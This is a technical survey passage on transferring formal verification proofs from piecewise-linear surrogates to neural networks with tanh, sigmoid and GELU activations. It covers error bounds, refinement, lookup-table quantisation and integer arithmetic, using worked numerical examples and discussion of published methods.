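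One line of work borrows *bisimulation* from the theory of concurrent processes, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, merges neurons in a layer if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each merged group in the previous layer. The smaller network computes exactly the same function. Few networks allow many such merges, so an approximate version lets the biases and total weights differ by up to a small tolerance.

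The approximate version covers smooth activations such as tanh, but its error bound grows quickly with depth. Each layer multiplies the earlier error by 2a, where a is the steepest activation slope times the number of neurons in the layer times the largest absolute weight. (The formula in the theorem has 2/a, but the recursion in its proof gives 2a.) For tanh with 50 neurons per layer and a largest absolute weight of 0.1, the factor is 10. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

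Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, measure the gap between two finished networks instead. They join the networks into one that outputs the difference, and compute the set of values this output can take. They tested the method on 27 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each original has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and its replacement has two hidden layers of 10. For one safety property, they enlarged the unsafe set by the gap bound and verified the small networks:

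| Result for the small network | Networks | Result for the original |
|---|---|---|
| safe with the margin | 18 | safe |
| uncertain | 6 | safe |
| uncertain | 3 | unsafe |

Of the 24 safe networks, all 18 with a gap bound of at most 0.0254 passed, and all six with a gap bound of at least 0.0369 failed.

Verifying all 27 small networks took about 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. The nine uncertain cases still need verification on the original networks, which takes 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds, so the method saves about 19% before adding the time to compute the gap bounds. The paper doesn't list that time. The computation analyses a joined network that contains the large one, so it could use up the whole saving, although Xiang and Shao conclude that the method significantly reduces the total time. Evaluating the original networks at the small networks' worst inputs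 might have settled some of the three unsafe cases without a full verification.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons that produce similar values on a set of sample inputs. The test network classifies handwritten digits and has six hidden layers of 300 neurons. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, proved robustness around 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes when run directly on this network. After removing 14.7% of the neurons, Ashok and colleagues lifted the result to the original network for 195 images in 36 minutes, including merging and lifting.

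Further merging made the lifting fail abruptly. With 18.1% of the neurons removed, only 63 results carried over. Removing another 25 neurons from a single early layer brought the reduction to 19.4%, and no results carried over. DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust for 196 images, so that network had hardly become less robust. The lifting failed because the accumulated error bound had become too large. Ashok and colleagues suggest undoing merges where the lifted bounds become too loose, which would be a refinement loop for merged neurons.

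However, the 195 lifted results are not transferred proofs, because the lifting theorem uses the distance between merged neurons on only a finite set of inputs. The neurons can differ more on other perturbed images in the input region. A sound version of the theorem would need a bound on that distance over the whole region.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

When a network controls a machine, its output affects its own next input, so a small gap can grow over time. Let xₜ be the state of the machine at step t and let the next state be F(xₜ, u), where u is the controller's output. One loop uses f as the controller, and a second loop starts from the same state and uses g. Call the second loop's state x̂ₜ and the distance between the two states Dₜ. Inserting F(xₜ, g(xₜ)) between the next states gives

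Dₜ₊₁ ≤ |F(xₜ, f(xₜ)) − F(xₜ, g(xₜ))| + |F(xₜ, g(xₜ)) − F(x̂ₜ, g(x̂ₜ))| ≤ Bδ + q·Dₜ.

Here B bounds how much the next state changes per unit of control, and q is a Lipschitz constant of one full step of the loop with g. Since D₀ = 0, after T steps

D_T ≤ Bδ·(1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)).

If q < 1, the distance never exceeds Bδ/(1 − q). If q = 1, the bound grows in proportion to time, and if q > 1, it grows exponentially. With B = 0.1 and δ = 0.06, the bound after 100 steps is just under 0.06 for q = 0.9, 0.6 for q = 1, and 15.7 for q = 1.05.

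Bounding q for the machine and controller together is important. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u, and the slope of g lies between −2 and −1. One step of the loop then has a slope between 0.8 and 0.9, so q = 0.9. Bounding the two parts separately gives q = 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, because taking absolute values discards the minus sign, which reflects the controller pushing the state back. The resulting bound after 100 steps is about 2.5 million instead of 0.06.

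A specification on the state at step t needs a margin based on Dₜ instead of δ. The gap bound must also hold at every state that the loop with f can visit. An engineer can check this one step at a time by taking the set of states that the loop with g can reach at step t, enlarging it by Dₜ, and confirming that the result lies inside the region where δ is valid.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, add the gap to the control signal instead of using a formula for Dₜ. At each step they compute every output the smaller controller can produce from the current set of states, enlarge that set of outputs by the gap bound, and compute all the states that can follow. If the enlargement is large enough, the resulting sets contain every state the system can reach under the original controller.

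They tested this on an adaptive cruise control system, replacing the controller, which had five hidden layers of 20 neurons, with a network that had two hidden layers of five. The bound on the gap between the two networks' acceleration commands was 1.0234. Analyzing 300 steps of 0.01 seconds took 1.099 seconds with the smaller network, compared with 12.355 seconds with the original. The gap bound has to be computed separately, but only once for all 300 steps.

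The method enlarges the control set by only half the gap bound, but it needs to enlarge it by the full bound. For example, if the small controller always outputs 0 and the original always outputs 1, the gap is 1, and enlarging the set {0} by 0.5 doesn't reach the true output. In the plotted cruise-control results, the smaller controller's sets enclose those of the original, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The correction adds almost no computation, but it widens the control set at every step, so the safety check has to be rerun.

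## Putting the error inside the verification problem

A single margin tightens every specification by the largest possible output gap, even if the gap is small at the inputs where g comes close to the limit. The alternative is to leave the specification unchanged and add the activation errors to the network that the verifier analyses. Each smooth neuron gets an *error variable*, which can take any value within the neuron's proved error bound. The solver searches for the input and errors that together bring the output closest to a violation.

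### The encoding for one neuron

The first neuron of the running example has a preactivation z between −1 and 1. On that range, T is a straight line plus multiples of two ReLUs, r₁ = ReLU(z + 0.5) and r₂ = ReLU(z − 0.5). With variables a₁ and a₂ that are 0 or 1, the mixed-integer constraints for the neuron's output h are:

- r₁ ≥ 0, r₁ ≥ z + 0.5, r₁ ≤ 1.5a₁, r₁ ≤ z + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a₁)
- r₂ ≥ 0, r₂ ≥ z − 0.5, r₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, r₂ ≤ z − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂)
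- h = −0.7616 + 0.5990(z + 1) + 0.3253r₁ − 0.3253r₂ + ε
- −0.0233 ≤ ε ≤ 0.0233

Without ε, these constraints would describe g. Schwartz and colleagues use the same encoding, but the inequalities in their appendix leave out the breakpoint shifts (here +0.5 and −0.5), so anyone copying them has to add the shifts.

A proof for this problem applies directly to f. For any input x, let each neuron's ε be tanh(z) − T(z), where z is the neuron's preactivation when f runs on x. Every ε is then within its bound, so these values satisfy all the constraints, and the output they give is f(x). If no permitted values violate the specification, f doesn't violate it either, so there is no need to bound the gap between the outputs of f and the surrogate.

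The argument uses only the preactivations of f, so the ranges and error bounds don't have to hold for g as well. An engineer can also add any other proved fact about f as a constraint.

A counterexample may be spurious, because the solver can combine errors that never occur together. In the running example, the lowest output the solver can reach is about −0.943, at x = −1, with errors of −0.0233, +0.0233 and −0.0233 at the three neurons. But the true errors of the first two neurons are zero at x = −1, and the real output is f(−1) = −0.8552. The engineer should therefore evaluate f at the input of every counterexample, as in the margin loop.

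### Comparison with a margin

The exact optimum of this problem is never looser than the margin from the recursion with the surrogate's slopes. For any input x and any permitted errors, the recursion bounds the difference between the encoded network and g at each layer, so the encoded output is at least g(x) − δ, and therefore at least min g − δ. This requires the slopes to hold for every preactivation the encoding allows. If the solver stops early, its bound is still valid but may be weaker than the margin.

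At spacing 0.5, the recursion with the slopes of tanh gives the bound y ≥ −0.947, and the error variables give y ≥ −0.943. The improvement comes entirely from the slopes, since the recursion also gives −0.943 with the surrogate's slopes. These two bounds match because all three errors lower the output at x = −1 and the third neuron stays on one linear piece.

The encoding does better when the slopes near g's worst input are smaller than the steepest slopes, or when one neuron's error reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs. In the second case, the two contributions can cancel because the neuron has a single error variable.

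Linking the error to the linear piece also helps. T is within 0.0142 of tanh on its inner pieces and within 0.0233 on the outer ones. For the first neuron, the constraints

a₂ ≤ a₁ and |ε| ≤ 0.0233 − 0.0091(a₁ − a₂)

apply the smaller limit whenever z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Doing the same for the other two neurons raises the proved limit to −0.915 without adding any 0-or-1 variables. The recursion with separate errors only reaches −0.925, because it has to allow the second neuron its largest error over the whole region.

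Extra facts about f can help even more. For example, if another analysis has proved that the third preactivation of f is always at least −0.4598, adding this constraint to the original encoding raises its limit from −0.943 to −0.897.

Error variables do not always give the tighter bound. The signed differential analysis on eight parts of the region gives a margin of 0.057, and with that margin an unmodified verifier proves y ≥ −0.902.

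### What the verifier has to accept

The encoding adds one continuous variable per smooth neuron but no case splits beyond those for the linear pieces. The extra variable leaves each neuron's output less constrained, which can weaken the solver's intermediate bounds and lengthen the search.

The bigger practical problem is tool support. Schwartz and colleagues note that mixed-integer solvers accept error variables directly and that SMT-based tools such as Marabou can treat them as extra bounded variables. Bound-propagation tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly would need code changes to propagate the error intervals.

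Tools that only read network files can still handle a slack variable if it is turned into an additional network input. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) describe this workaround in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, though they didn't need it for their own experiments. The new input has its own bounds, and a skip connection adds it at the right neuron. Treating error variables this way requires one extra input per smooth neuron. The running example would have four inputs instead of one, which is harmless, but a network with a thousand smooth neurons would have a thousand extra inputs, far too many for a verifier that splits the input region.

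A margin is therefore the better first attempt. It keeps the verification problem the same size as for g alone and works with any complete verifier. Error variables are worth trying when the proof fails by a small amount and the margin is much larger than the gap at g's worst input.

### Experiments on learned activations

Schwartz and colleagues tested their encoding on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). In a KAN, each connection between neurons has its own learned one-variable function, and the neurons add up the results. In these experiments, each function was a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. The functions all differ, so one table of errors can't cover the whole network the way it can when every neuron uses tanh.

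The 14 networks had between 20 and about 53,000 parameters. Most approximated known formulas, and others predicted the weather or a knee angle from the sensors of a prosthesis. The input regions were boxes centred on zero, with radii from 0.01 to 5. For each network, Schwartz and colleagues computed an output range with the same number of pieces for every function, and again with the same total divided by the knapsack method. With an average of five pieces per function and a radius of 0.01, some of the widths were:

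| What the network computes | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Uniform pieces | Optimised pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two numbers | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Solution of a heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| Knee angle | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

Optimising the pieces narrowed the range on 10 of the 13 networks that finished and made no difference on one, which has only one function to approximate. On the other two, the product and knee-angle networks, it gave a wider range than either uniform pieces or interval arithmetic. It also widened the range on these two networks at radius 0.1. Schwartz and colleagues don't explain these cases. One possible reason is that the knapsack minimises the recursion's gap bound, which doesn't account for cancellation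 or local slopes, whereas the solver's optimum depends on both.

On seven networks, five uniform pieces gave the same width as interval arithmetic to three decimals. The widths are also very large for such small boxes. Over a box of radius 0.01, the product of two numbers varies by only 0.0002, so a network that has learned the product even roughly should not have an output range of width 0.9. Most of that width probably comes from the approximation. The pieces are computed once per network and reused for every box, so a tiny box may get pieces designed for a much wider range. Recomputing the ranges and pieces for each box would probably reduce the width more than moving pieces between functions, but it would mean repeating the setup each time.

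The largest network computes power flows in an electrical grid and has 6,656 learned functions. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per optimisation, both methods timed out on it at all but the smallest numbers of pieces, and Schwartz and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The weather network, with 2,784 functions, was the largest to finish.

### Refining around spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample identifies neurons whose values in the solver's answer don't lie on the true curve. Early work used only the fact that one had occurred. Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) enclosed the sigmoid in boxes of width p and height p/4, and narrowed all of them after each spurious counterexample.

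Pulina and Tacchella tested the tool on a small network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis. In about six seconds and 11 rounds of the loop, the tool proved that the prediction stays within ±0.575 metres. It found a real counterexample for ±0.55 metres. They also found that adding spurious counterexamples to the training data produced safer networks.

Wu and colleagues refine only where the counterexample is wrong. Their method works in four steps:

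1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Run a piecewise-linear verifier. If it finds a proof, the property holds for f.
3. Otherwise, compare each neuron's value in the counterexample with the true sigmoid. If all of them match, the counterexample is real.
4. For neurons that don't match, add a bound made of at most two straight pieces. It touches the curve at the counterexample's preactivation and excludes the false value. Return to step 2.

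The same idea works well on the running example. At the encoding's worst point, x = −1, all three neurons have false values, and one tangent per neuron excludes them. The first neuron's constraint is h ≥ −0.7616 + 0.42(z + 1), the second's is h ≤ z, and the third's comes from the tangent to tanh at −0.485. These three linear constraints raise the proved lower bound from −0.943 to −0.866, close to f's minimum of −0.860, without adding any pieces.

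The solver's worst input also moves from −1 to about −0.870, where f is −0.8598. That value refutes y ≥ −0.858 after one refinement, whereas the margin loop without a local search needed a spacing of 0.125. Some neuron values in the new counterexample are still false, so step 3 alone would have classified it as spurious, but evaluating f at its input reveals the violation.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network generated altered versions of each image, such as sheared digits, using one output sigmoid per pixel value (784 for digits and 3,072 for photographs). For the first pair of digit networks, refinement increased the average size of the largest alteration they could certify from 0.139, with straight-line enclosures and branching, to 0.157, but the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. On four other sigmoid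 networks, where the method started from a more precise enclosure, refinement increased the number of verified images from 230 to 299.

Giving every sigmoid two or three evenly spaced pieces from the start did worse than refinement on all six pairs of digit networks, and worse than using no extra pieces on five of them. A surrogate built in advance has the same weakness when there are hundreds of smooth neurons and only a few matter for the property. The test doesn't rule out a well-designed surrogate, since it used equal spacing and the same number of pieces for every sigmoid.

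For such networks, this kind of refinement is better than a margin, especially when there are only a few specifications to check. For many specifications over the same region, a gap bound takes less work, because refinement may need new constraints for the counterexamples each specification produces.

Marabou now has a related refinement mode built in, but it supports only sigmoid and tanh, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). Marabou's interface to mixed-integer solvers can encode piecewise-linear functions exactly but only relaxes other functions, so an engineer who wants an exact encoding has to supply the piecewise-linear surrogate.

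*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies a similar loop to piecewise-linear networks. The method evaluates the network at each proposed counterexample and, if the counterexample is spurious, uses the violated activations to choose which activations to encode exactly next. Because the number of activations is finite, the process can reach a fully exact encoding, whereas refinement on a smooth network has no such end point.

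### Enclosing f between two ReLU networks

If a ReLU network is never above f, any lower bound proved for the network also holds for f, without error variables or a margin. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) construct such a network and another that is never below f. They built the networks to bound the output's distribution when the inputs are random, but they point out that the construction also lets tools like Marabou handle smooth activations.

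For each activation, they build one piecewise-linear function above the curve and another below it. Where the curve bends downward, chords give the lower function and tangents give the upper one, and the roles are reversed where it bends upward. To get a lower bound on a neuron's output, they connect its lower function to the lower versions of earlier neurons with positive weights and to the upper versions of those with negative weights. This works for non-decreasing activations because lowering the input never raises the output.

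In the running example, the lower network uses tangents to tanh at −1, −0.5 and 0 for the first and third neurons, where their inputs are negative, and at 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. Its minimum is −0.876, at x = −0.744. The upper network's minimum is −0.849, so any limit above that is false for f. At this spacing, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Limit c for which y ≥ c is proved |
|---|---|
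| Margin from the recursion with the slopes of tanh | −0.947 |
| Error variables | −0.943 |
| Error variables linked to the pieces | −0.915 |
| Margin from signed differences, eight parts | −0.902 |
| Lower ReLU network | −0.876 |
| Error variables and three tangents | −0.866 |
| True minimum of f | −0.860 |

The lower network does well here because its functions touch tanh at the tangent points, whereas an error variable allows the same error everywhere on a piece. But the lower network has more pieces than g, so the comparison slightly favours it.

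Kofnov and colleagues prove that both bounding networks come arbitrarily close to f as the number of pieces grows. They illustrate this with a tanh network that has three hidden layers of 12 neurons and classifies iris flowers from two measurements. With 10 segments for each convex or concave part of the tanh curve, f and its two bounds were almost indistinguishable on a plot. Their experiments used only small networks, and they list larger ones as future work.

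This construction is preferable to a margin when the available verifier accepts only ordinary ReLU networks, the activations are non-decreasing, and the recursion's gap bound is too loose. It doesn't apply directly to GELU, which decreases for inputs below about −0.75. Kofnov and colleagues rewrite some other non-monotone functions, including products and powers, as sequences of monotone steps, and GELU would need similar treatment.

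In deeper networks, most hidden neurons need both an upper and a lower version, which roughly doubles the size of the problem. Using two versions also prevents errors from cancelling. If a neuron feeds two others and the network subtracts their outputs, the lower network uses the neuron's lower version on one route and its upper version on the other, as if the neuron could have two values at once. A single error variable for the neuron avoids this by giving it the same value on both routes.

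## Deployed activations computed by lookup tables and integer arithmetic

A transferred proof covers f, which uses the exact tanh, but much of the hardware that runs neural networks never evaluates tanh. Instead, it rounds the preactivation to a small integer and looks up the output in a stored table, which can introduce an error as large as the surrogate's.

### An 8-bit activation, step by step

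*Quantisation* replaces a network's real numbers with small integers. LiteRT, Google's runtime for phones and embedded devices, relates the two by

real value = (integer − zero point) × scale.

The scale is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero point is the integer that represents 0. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* fixes both for the outputs of some operations. Tanh outputs have scale 1/128 and zero point 0, so the integers from −128 to 127 represent values from −1 to 127/128. Sigmoid outputs have scale 1/256 and zero point −128, so the same integers represent values from 0 to 255/256.

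Suppose a tanh neuron has inputs in [−4, 4]. Dividing this range into 256 steps gives an input scale of 1/32. For z = 0.7, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products, plus a bias, in a 32-bit integer.
2. It rescales the sum to the activation's input scale and rounds it. Here 0.7 × 32 = 22.4 becomes 22.
3. It uses this integer to find a table entry. In Arm's definition of a table operator for neural-network hardware, the code adds 128 to the signed input, so 22 selects position 150.
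4. The entry is 76, because tanh(22/32) × 128 = 76.3. It represents 76/128 = 0.5938, whereas tanh(0.7) = 0.6044.

The source code of TensorFlow (2017), in a copy kept with Android, fills the lookup table before inference starts. For each of the 256 possible inputs, it converts the integer to a real number, computes tanh, divides by the output scale, rounds, and limits the result to the permitted integers. The sigmoid uses the same routine.

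Tables are common elsewhere too. Synopsys' *TanH Prototype and Function List* describes a table-based tanh routine, and Ambiq's *tanh* describes one for a compiler that takes LiteRT models. Tables are also used with floating-point numbers. In *Use lookup table for Fp16 Tanh activation in hardware with SVE*, Bayir (2024) added a table for 16-bit floating-point numbers to Arm's library.

An engineer still has to find out which code runs on the device. The TensorFlow file also contains an 8-bit tanh that uses fixed-point arithmetic instead of a table. Google warns that hardware may deviate from its specification and says it can't give hard guarantees. TensorFlow's table-filling code rounds ties away from zero, while NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* specifies rounding them to the even integer. If two runtimes resolve a tie in the table's input differently, they read neighbouring entries, which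 differ by 1/32 near zero.

### The error of an 8-bit tanh

Rounding the input moves it by at most half a step, or 1/64 ≈ 0.0156. Since tanh has slope at most 1, its output changes by no more than the same amount. Rounding the output adds at most 1/256 ≈ 0.0039, so the total error is at most 5/256 ≈ 0.0195.

The error from clipping needs a separate check. Above z ≈ 3.12, tanh(z) × 128 rounds to 128, but the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the table returns 127/128 ≈ 0.9922. The error reaches 0.0071 at z = 4, which exceeds the ordinary output rounding error. However, tanh is so flat there that input rounding adds almost nothing, and the total error stays below 0.0195. Negative outputs are not clipped because −128 is available.

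Because the table is finite, its maximum error can also be computed exactly. Each entry is used for all inputs within half a step of its grid point. Tanh is increasing, so the largest error for that entry occurs at one end of this interval. Checking both ends of all 256 intervals gives a maximum error of 0.0184, near z = ±0.203.

The table's error is nearly as large as the surrogate T's error of 0.0233 on [−1, 1]. The table's error shrinks if the input scale fits the range better. With inputs in [−1, 1] and an input scale of 1/128, each of the two rounding errors is at most 0.0039, so their sum is at most 0.0078.

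Converters usually choose the scale from sample data, so some inputs in the region may fall outside the table's range. This matters little for tanh, which is almost constant beyond ±4. It can be serious for GELU, which keeps growing as its input increases while the table returns its last entry, so the error has no upper limit without a proved preactivation range.

### Interpolated tables and integer formulas

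A 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values, so a full table of 16-bit outputs would take 128 kilobytes for each activation function. Code can instead store fewer points and interpolate between them. For example, TensorFlow's 16-bit softmax uses one table of 513 entries for the exponential function on [−10, 0] and another for 1/(1 + x) on [0, 1].

The chord formula bounds the error from linear interpolation. The exponential table has 512 intervals, each 10/512 ≈ 0.0195 wide, and the second derivative is at most 1, so the error is at most 0.000048 before rounding. Cutting the function off at −10 ignores values up to 0.000045.

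Some hardware stores lines instead of points. In AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration*, the high bits of the input select a slope and an offset, and the low bits give the position along that line. If the software rounds slopes and offsets separately, neighbouring lines may not meet at the breakpoint. The function then has small jumps, which a sum of ReLUs can't reproduce.

Other implementations use formulas that need only integers. A second-order polynomial a(x + b)² + c is convenient for this. If the integer q represents x = Sq, where S is the scale, then

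a(x + b)² + c = aS²·[(q + b/S)² + c/(aS²)].

The software rounds b/S and c/(aS²) to integers before inference. During inference it adds, squares and adds again, and it records aS² as the scale of the result. Rounding b/S shifts the polynomial horizontally by at most S/2, and the error bound has to include that shift.

*I-BERT* (2021) runs the language model RoBERTa in integer arithmetic, using second-order polynomials with maximum errors of 0.018 for GELU and 0.0019 for softmax. It computes these functions on 32-bit integers and then converts the results to 8 bits, which can add a noticeable error. If the 8-bit output has to cover GELU values from −0.17 to 4, rounding adds an error of up to half a step, or about 0.008, which raises the maximum total for GELU to about 0.026.

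The integer version of RoBERTa scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the original on GLUE, a set of language tests. This is good evidence that the integer version is accurate enough to be useful, but an average score doesn't bound how far the two models' outputs can differ on a particular input.

### Two ways to include the table in a proof

Suppose the first neuron of the running example, with z in [−1, 1], uses the 8-bit table for [−4, 4]. The goal is a lower bound on the neuron's deployed output h.

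One way is to keep T and add the errors. T is within 0.0233 of tanh, and tanh is within 0.0195 of the table, so T and the table differ by at most 0.0428. T never falls below −0.7616, so h ≥ −0.804. Comparing T with the table directly lowers that bound on the difference to 0.0350 and proves h ≥ −0.797.

The other way is to encode the table exactly. A table without interpolation is a step function, and only 65 of its entries, those for integers k from −32 to 32, can occur here. Let tⱼ be the output stored for integer j, and let bⱼ be a variable that is 0 or 1. The mixed-integer constraints are:

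- 32z − 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 32z + 0.5
- Σⱼ bⱼ = 1
- k = Σⱼ j·bⱼ and h = Σⱼ tⱼ·bⱼ

The solver then finds the true minimum of the table, −97/128 = −0.7578. At a tie, the first constraint allows either neighbouring integer, so the proof holds whatever rule the hardware uses for ties.

The exact encoding uses 65 binary variables, whereas T needs two. It also requires a mixed-integer or SMT solver, because a ReLU network is continuous and can't represent a jump. An interpolated table whose lines meet is easier to encode because it is a continuous piecewise-linear function. The ReLU construction for surrogates reproduces it without activation error, so only the rounding of the interpolated values needs a bound. The engineer can also choose the table as the surrogate from the start.

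In a deep network, the recursion in the first approach must use the slopes of tanh or T to carry differences forward from earlier layers. A step function has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump after an arbitrarily small change of input. The bound on the table's error must also hold over the preactivations that the deployed network can receive.

### The running example with tables

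If all three neurons use 8-bit tables for [−4, 4], and the weights and the input x are exact, the deployed output falls to −0.875, for example at x = −1, although f never goes below −0.860. The deployed function therefore violates the specification y ≥ −0.87, even though f satisfies it.

More bits don't always help. The next table gives the minimum for several bit widths, with each b-bit table dividing [−4, 4] into 2^b input steps:

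| Bits | Input step | Output step | Minimum output | Is y ≥ −0.90 true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1.000 | no |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/16 | −0.875 | yes |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/32 | −0.938 | no |
| 7 | 1/16 | 1/64 | −0.938 | no |
| 8 | 1/32 | 1/128 | −0.875 | yes |
| 10 | 1/128 | 1/512 | −0.863 | yes |

The property holds with 5 bits, fails with 6 and 7, and holds again with 8. At the worst inputs for 5, 6 and 7 bits, the third neuron's preactivation rounds to −0.5, where tanh is −0.4621. The 5-bit table stores this as −7/16 = −0.4375, which is closer to zero. The 6-bit table stores it as −15/32 = −0.4688, which is further from zero, and the final weight of 2 doubles the difference. A proof for one bit width therefore does not guarantee that the property holds for another, even one with more bits.

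Attack tests also suggest that more coarsely quantized networks aren't always more fragile. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) tested handwritten-digit classifiers with 100 hidden neurons against a standard gradient-based attack. Using fewer weight bits tended to improve robustness, including in networks with sigmoid activations. But resisting one attack doesn't rule out other counterexamples.

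Adding error bounds can't prove y ≥ −0.90 for the 8-bit tables. The bound on the gap between f and the deployed function is 4.4 × 0.0195 = 0.086, so even the exact minimum of f proves only y ≥ −0.946. A finer surrogate wouldn't help, because it doesn't reduce the table's error.

Fitting the input scale to [−1, 1] reduces the table's contribution to 4.4 × 0.0078 = 0.034. Adding the margin of 0.0068 for the surrogate with spacing 0.125 gives 0.041. That surrogate's minimum is −0.8572, which proves y ≥ −0.898, just enough. The engineer would have to deploy the new scale, since the proof doesn't apply to the old one.

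### Bounding the effect of quantising the whole network

In practice, conversion also rounds the weights and biases, so the two networks no longer share them as f and g do. For this case, *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a differential method that bounds the gap between a ReLU network and a version whose weights, biases and activations are all integers.

The preactivation difference follows the general formula for two networks with different weights, plus a new term, ρ, for the error from rounding the layer's result. This error is at most half a step in either direction. The quantised activation also clips above an upper limit, so a quantised neuron has six possible patterns instead of three, and each pair of neurons has 18 combinations instead of nine.

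QEBVerif first propagates these differences through the network, either as intervals or as symbolic expressions in the inputs. If the resulting bound is too wide, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer problem, which makes the method complete. It adds the difference bounds for hidden neurons to this problem to speed up the solver.

In a small example with 4-bit weights, the largest gap over nine integer inputs is 0.067. If only the weights are rounded and the activations stay real-valued, the largest gap is 0.044, so rounding the activations accounts for about a third of the gap.

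Zhang and colleagues tested the first stage on digit classifiers with 150 tasks each. A task was to prove that the score of the predicted class changes by less than a limit between 1 and 8. With 8-bit weights and activations, the numbers of proofs were:

| Hidden layers | Separate ranges, subtracted | Differences as intervals | Symbolic differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
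| 2 of 100 neurons | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 neurons | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Some of the unproved tasks may be false, so these figures don't show how many proofs the first stage missed. On the largest network, the symbolic analysis took about 274 seconds per task.

Symbolic differences weren't always better. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, with inputs varying by up to three integer steps, they proved 24 of 25 tasks at 8 bits, while the other two methods proved none. At 4 bits, symbolic differences proved none and the other methods proved 15 each. Running both analyses and keeping the tighter bound is safer.

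Those collision-avoidance tasks are also small enough to settle without a verifier. The network has five inputs, each with seven possible integer values, so there are only 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Running both networks on every combination gives the exact gap, up to rounding on the computer used for the test. Exhaustive testing is impractical for digit images, which have 784 inputs.

QEBVerif handles only ReLU, so it can't compare a tanh network with its integer version. But its formula for the preactivation difference doesn't depend on the activation, so an engineer could combine it with the bound αΔ ± r that Kern and colleagues derive for smooth activations, using the table's error as e. Because ρ already includes the input rounding, e would only have to cover the output error, which is 0.0039 for the 8-bit tanh, or 0.0071 where it clips. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this extension,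 and the method would no longer be complete, because the mixed-integer stage can't encode tanh exactly.

### Verifying the integer network directly

An integer network is a finite object, so a solver can check the original specification on it without reference to f. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, do this by representing every value as a string of bits and giving the resulting formula to an SMT solver, so the proof includes each rounding step.

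The dependence on bit width in the running example also occurs in real networks. Henzinger and colleagues report that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had earlier constructed a network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the numerical precision, and had observed the same effect in networks used in practice.

Solvers based on linear programming work poorly on such networks, because rounding turns even a ReLU into a staircase. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Henzinger and colleagues therefore make the bit-level formula smaller in three ways:

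1. They work out in advance which variables and constraints have a fixed value.
2. They give each remaining variable only as many bits as it needs.
3. They remove calculations that repeat at the level of bits.

Together, these changes made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier bit-level tools on two robustness benchmarks.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the specification may use bitwise operations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-valued ReLU networks. The result matters less for 8-bit networks because the proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits, which a short problem description can specify by writing the bit width in binary. When the width is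 fixed at 8, running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

The experiments use ReLU networks, but the same approach should work for lookup tables. A bit-level solver can represent an 8-bit tanh as a list of 256 cases, without computing the exponential function. This avoids the open question about deciding properties of exact tanh networks, because the deployed network doesn't use exact tanh. The practical obstacle is size, since each neuron can add as many as 256 cases and the solver must also encode every multiplication bit by bit.

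For a small integer network, direct verification is therefore better than transferring a proof from g, because it needs no gap bound. For a larger network, a transfer may be the only practical choice. The gap bound must then include the errors from the table, the weights and the rounding between layers, and the original specification must have enough slack to absorb them all.

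## Deployed activations computed by polynomials

Some deployed networks compute their activations with polynomials instead of tables. A polynomial can approximate tanh or GELU far more closely than an 8-bit table, but only on the interval it was fitted to. Outside that interval, the error can be thousands of times larger than the activation.

### Where polynomials replace activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. A client encrypts an image, the server runs the network on the encrypted values, and only the client can read the result. The standard scheme for neural networks is CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It packs many real numbers into one ciphertext and supports addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers to other positions. These operations are enough to apply weights and biases, but not to compute a tanh or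 test whether a number is positive. The server therefore can't run a ReLU or the piecewise-linear surrogate g, and every activation has to be replaced by a polynomial.

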